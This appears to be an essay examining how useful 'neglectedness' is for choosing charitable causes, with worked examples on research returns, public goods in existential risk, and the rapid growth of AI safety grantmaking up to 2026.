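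Donny Feng, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three reasons why returns may rise: large upfront costs, learning from experience, and network effects, in which each investment makes the others more useful. His main example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, mostly solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, but solar still supplies only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity. Further investment lowers costs and encourages people to build storage and power lines. A huge industry can therefore still have rising returns, but it's less clear that a donor's extra million would make a difference to solar, since private investors already have good reasons to build solar farms.

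Some projects are all-or-nothing, such as developing a vaccine or building the ring of volcanic gas sensors imagined at the start. The first million spent on such a project is useful only if the rest of the funding follows.

For research, however, people usually don't know the total cost in advance, and this uncertainty brings back something close to diminishing returns. Suppose that a breakthrough will cost between $1 million and $10 billion, and that the cost is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range. If the field has spent $10 million without success, the next million has about a 1 in 70 chance of completing the work. If it has spent $1 billion without success, the chance is about 1 in 2,300. An extra million is therefore more than 30 times as likely to complete the work in the field that has spent less, even though each dollar spent before the breakthrough achieves nothing by itself.

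### Is the framework any easier than a direct estimate?

Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, lists three meanings of "neglected": that more money would lead to more promising work, that you care about the problem much more than society does, or that few people and dollars go to it. Only the first is close to what a donor wants to know. People tend to measure one of the others because it's easier, but Oesterheld argues that it is difficult to infer the first from these measurements, because the curve that relates money to results can differ in scale and shape between problems.

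Other critics say the framework is circular, because anyone who knows all three factors already knows the marginal value and could have estimated it directly, without measuring the whole problem or everyone else's spending. Matheny did this for asteroids in a 2007 paper. He estimated that a $20 billion system to find and deflect them would gain a year of human life for about $2.50, and his calculation didn't depend on how much work others were already doing on the problem.

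Defenders reply that people can judge the three parts more reliably than the whole. Hardly anyone can say how much good $1,000 would do in AI safety research, but an analyst can look up how much the field spends and at least make a reasoned guess about what would happen if that spending doubled. This is a reasonable defence for scale and spending, up to a point, but most of the difficulty is in judging solvability, which 80,000 Hours itself considers the hardest factor to score because it depends on the future. If analysts have no idea how solvable various problems are and give them all similar scores, they are ranking the problems by scale divided by spending. The assumption of logarithmic returns then determines the result, without any evidence that it holds for these problems.

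Analysts also have to adjust solvability for work that helps with a problem indirectly, because 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort as spending. Its example is ageing, which few researchers try to prevent directly, although much ordinary medical research contributes. Analysts are supposed to give ageing a lower solvability score because others have already tried many of the promising approaches. Similarly, a donor who counts only the money aimed at the very worst pandemics will overstate the value of the next grant unless they lower solvability to account for what health ministries already do.

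Direct evidence about particular projects is better where it exists. 80,000 Hours accepts this for fields such as health, where researchers have measured what past programmes achieved, but finds such evidence extremely hard to get for political advocacy and original research, which make up much of the work on existential risk. A reasonable compromise is to use the framework to choose which fields to search and to stop using it once there is a specific proposal. If a charity proposes to store a million face masks, a donor should ask what they cost, how well they work and who would get them. The total budget for biosecurity matters only because another funder might buy the masks anyway.

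### Where one problem ends and another begins

How neglected a problem looks depends on how broadly an analyst defines it. 80,000 Hours points out that malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of global health. Someone who wants to make a cause look good can keep narrowing its definition until it covers hardly any existing spending. At the extreme, helping one poor person who currently gets no aid is a completely neglected problem, but this doesn't make that person cheaper to help than anyone else.

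Much of this difficulty disappears if the analyst defines the problem the same way when measuring scale and spending. Suppose a problem with a $1 billion budget consists of 100 equal parts. Each part has a budget of $10 million and 1 per cent of the scale, so scale divided by spending is the same for each part as for the whole. An analyst who compares the scale of the whole problem with the budget of one part makes that part look 100 times better than it is. People come close to this mistake when they compare the Biological Weapons Convention's tiny budget with the whole danger of engineered pandemics.

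Defining a problem more narrowly can show where funding is missing, because a problem may be well funded while one of the best ways of dealing with it gets almost nothing. Governments spend enormous sums to deter or prevent nuclear war, for example, but very little on working out how to feed people if harvests fail after one. Some critics therefore want donors to look for neglected solutions instead of neglected problems. Even 80,000 Hours illustrates crowdedness with a solution, mass immunisation, which governments and large foundations already fund.

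This advice is good for a donor choosing between grants, but a neglected solution in a crowded field deserves extra suspicion, because thousands of specialists have had the chance to notice it and may have rejected it for good reasons. Solutions are also a poor basis for long-term plans. A student choosing a career can expect pandemics to matter in 20 years, but the best way of stopping them may have changed several times by then.

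### Past and future spending

The usual measure of neglect is what the world spends on a risk in a year, but the harm may be spread over a century. A danger that will be most serious in 2080 can look badly neglected today because most of the people who will work on it haven't started yet.

If the $10 million field grows by 20 per cent a year while the $1 billion field stays the same size, they will spend about $260 million and $10 billion over ten years. If a project would do equal good at any time in the decade, these totals are the right comparison, and the small field's advantage falls from a factor of 100 to about 38. 80,000 Hours recognises the problem but has no general way to solve it. It suggests considering where resources are heading and avoiding extremely high neglectedness scores for any field.

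Past spending matters too. Private donors now give very little to nuclear security, but earlier generations left it with treaties, hotlines, trained specialists and decades of research. AI safety has much more money today but a much shorter history. Nuclear risk looks less neglected when we count this earlier work as well as current private funding.

Neither adjustment is simple, because the value of work depends on when it is done. If advanced AI caused a catastrophe within ten years, money that donors would have spent in 2045 would come too late to help prevent it. Early work can also influence later work, for example by training the people who will lead the field. Future spending weakens the case for acting now mainly where the danger develops slowly and a later generation could do the work equally well.

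### What other funders may know

Neglect can be a sign that work on a problem is not worth paying for. If all donors had the same values, were well informed and wanted to do as much good as possible, they would move money to wherever the next dollar did the most good, until it did equal good in every field they funded. Among these fields, a newcomer could then infer nothing about marginal value from a small budget. Fields with no money would be worse places to give, which would be why nobody funded them.

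Real funders are less careful than this, but they don't choose at random either. Suppose 50 out of 100 causes are valuable and 50 are worthless. If funders are fairly good judges, they might support 40 of the valuable causes and 5 of the worthless ones. Of the 55 unfunded causes, only 10 are valuable, or 18 per cent. Now suppose funders choose for a reason unrelated to value, such as whether the benefits go to voters in their own country. Half of the unfunded causes are then valuable. The unfunded causes are equally neglected in both cases, but each is nearly three times as likely to be valuable in the second.

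For this reason, 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons. It thinks this is common, because society undervalues some of those who would benefit, especially future generations. There are good reasons to expect society to provide too little protection from global catastrophes, even if the work is valuable.

### Why valuable work can go unfunded

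Bostrom points out that safety from extinction is a global public good. A country that counts only the benefit to its own citizens could therefore stop spending on it too early. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people. If it spends on safety until the last dollar brings its own citizens one dollar of benefit, that dollar brings humanity about $25, assuming everyone's life has the same value. For a country with five million people, the last dollar would bring humanity about $1,600.

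These calculations count only people alive today. Future generations would gain far more. Bostrom imagines that they would pay astronomical sums for slightly more safety now, but they have no way to pay us. Someone who cares about the whole world, or about later centuries, should therefore expect to find good projects that governments have left unfunded for reasons unrelated to whether the projects would work.

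The problem is less serious when one country can do the work alone and would gain enough to justify it. Bostrom notes that any state with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids, and the United States has paid for most of the work so far. He expects other dangers to require nearly every country to cooperate, because one state that kept developing a dangerous technology could undo the efforts of the rest. Knowing that a risk is neglected for this reason also helps show what work is needed. If governments would gain from an agreement but don't trust each other, a donor may achieve more by paying for research on inspections than by funding a small part of the defence.

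Governments also learn from disasters, as they did from the 2010 ash cloud and Ebola, but nobody can learn from human extinction after it happens. A government that prepares mainly for the kinds of disaster it has already experienced may handle floods and epidemics reasonably well, but it will underprepare for anything that can happen only once. Smaller disasters can partly correct this. Bostrom thinks a major catastrophe short of extinction might boost efforts to reduce existential risk, though he calls this the worst possible way to concentrate people's minds.

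A third cause is electoral. Healy and Malhotra found that American voters rewarded politicians for disaster relief but not for preparedness, although each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of damage. This evidence is unusually useful because it covers both neglect and value. Politicians can have little reason to fund even very good preparation, so the lack of such spending is weak evidence that preparation doesn't work.

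The study covers ordinary natural disasters in one country, and its $15 figure doesn't measure the return on AI safety research or pandemic treaties. Voters may also have had reasons other than short-sightedness. People who receive relief know they received it, but few voters know who strengthened a levee or what would have happened otherwise, and they need to know both to give a politician credit. Scope insensitivity adds to the problem.

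Given these causes, low government spending should not count heavily against existential risk work. But the causes apply equally to good and bad projects, so they can't show that a particular project would succeed. Bostrom himself warns that acting ahead of a danger can easily backfire. Leaders could use speculative threats to justify military aggression, expensive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, which could increase existential risk.

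The causes also explain neglect by governments and markets much better than neglect by donors who already care about the whole world. Such donors do not need to receive a share of the benefits or win votes. If several foundations devoted to existential risk have examined a proposal and turned it down, the public-good argument is no reason for a newcomer to ignore their judgement. The newcomer needs to find out who has neglected the project and whether they ever considered it.

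### AI safety after the money arrived

In 2017 donors gave about $9 million to AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. They are on course to commit about 200 times as much in 2026. If nothing else had changed, the next dollar in 2026 would, under the logarithmic rule, do about 1/200 as much good as in 2017 and a little over a quarter as much as in 2025.

Other changes could offset some of the fall in marginal value. Researchers can now study AI systems unlike any that existed in 2017, and some of the early money paid the start-up costs of a new field. More capable AI may also have made the problem larger or more urgent. But donors can no longer rely on neglect alone to justify another grant for AI safety.

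AI safety grantmaking may now be short of people rather than money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world decide on AI safety grants. If they distribute $1.8 billion this year, that is an average of $30 million to $60 million each. Luke Muehlhauser, who helps to run Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

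80,000 Hours treats this as a reason for more people to become grantmakers. It discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and most of its evidence comes from grantmakers, who may overrate their own work. But it also describes a problem of adverse selection, since an unfunded proposal may have been rejected for good reasons. A new grantmaker who approves what experienced colleagues rejected will spend the money but may not do much good.

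There may also be too few good projects. Peter Favaloro, who makes grants for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, agreed in an earlier forum comment that a lack of staff had held back the organisation's spending. But he added that when it looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. That was before the recent growth, so there may be more such projects now. Grantmakers can also help create projects. 80,000 Hours gives the example of two researchers leaving a major laboratory who probably would not have founded their new organisation if their grant had come later.

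A single score for neglectedness hides this difference between money and people. The forum post *A formalization of negelectness* argues that a field with plenty of money and little talent should not count as "somewhat neglected", because it specifically needs talent. 80,000 Hours' scoring tables treat $1.8 billion as equivalent to about 18,000 workers, but McAleese estimated that AI safety had only about 1,100 in 2025. The gap is smaller than it looks because safety researchers are expensive and need computing power, but even at $500,000 each, $1.8 billion would pay for 3,600 people.

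Suppose, as a simple model, that a field's output is proportional to the square root of the product of its money and its number of people. If money grows 3.6 times, as grants did between 2025 and 2026, and the number of people stays the same, the next dollar adds about half as much output as before, while the next person adds nearly twice as much. The square root is chosen for convenience, but any model in which money and people depend on each other to be productive gives a similar result. The field's new wealth is therefore a weaker reason against joining it than against donating to it.

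Large grants are the quickest way to spend money with few staff, and Coefficient Giving has recently made several. But they also make the field depend on a few organisations. Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, argues that this is already a danger in American politics, where a handful of advocacy groups with similar tactics stand to receive most of the new donations. He fears that too much visible money going through so few groups would provoke opponents, make politicians suspicious and discourage other approaches.

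Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in exchange for overriding many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thinks other politicians will now be afraid to propose compromises.

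This is one episode, and Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it probably would not have passed anyway. The safety groups made their decision because they expected to get a better law by waiting. But the basic worry doesn't depend on who was right about the bill. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regret grants they now consider harmful, such as advocacy that caused a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach. The logarithmic model assumes that an extra dollar always does some good, but in politics it can do harm even when the field is small.

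Leicht still wants donors to give, but to a wider range of organisations, including some that disagree with the present groups, before the largest donations arrive. Donors could also wait until there are more people and projects to fund, but waiting is risky if dangerous systems are only a few years away.
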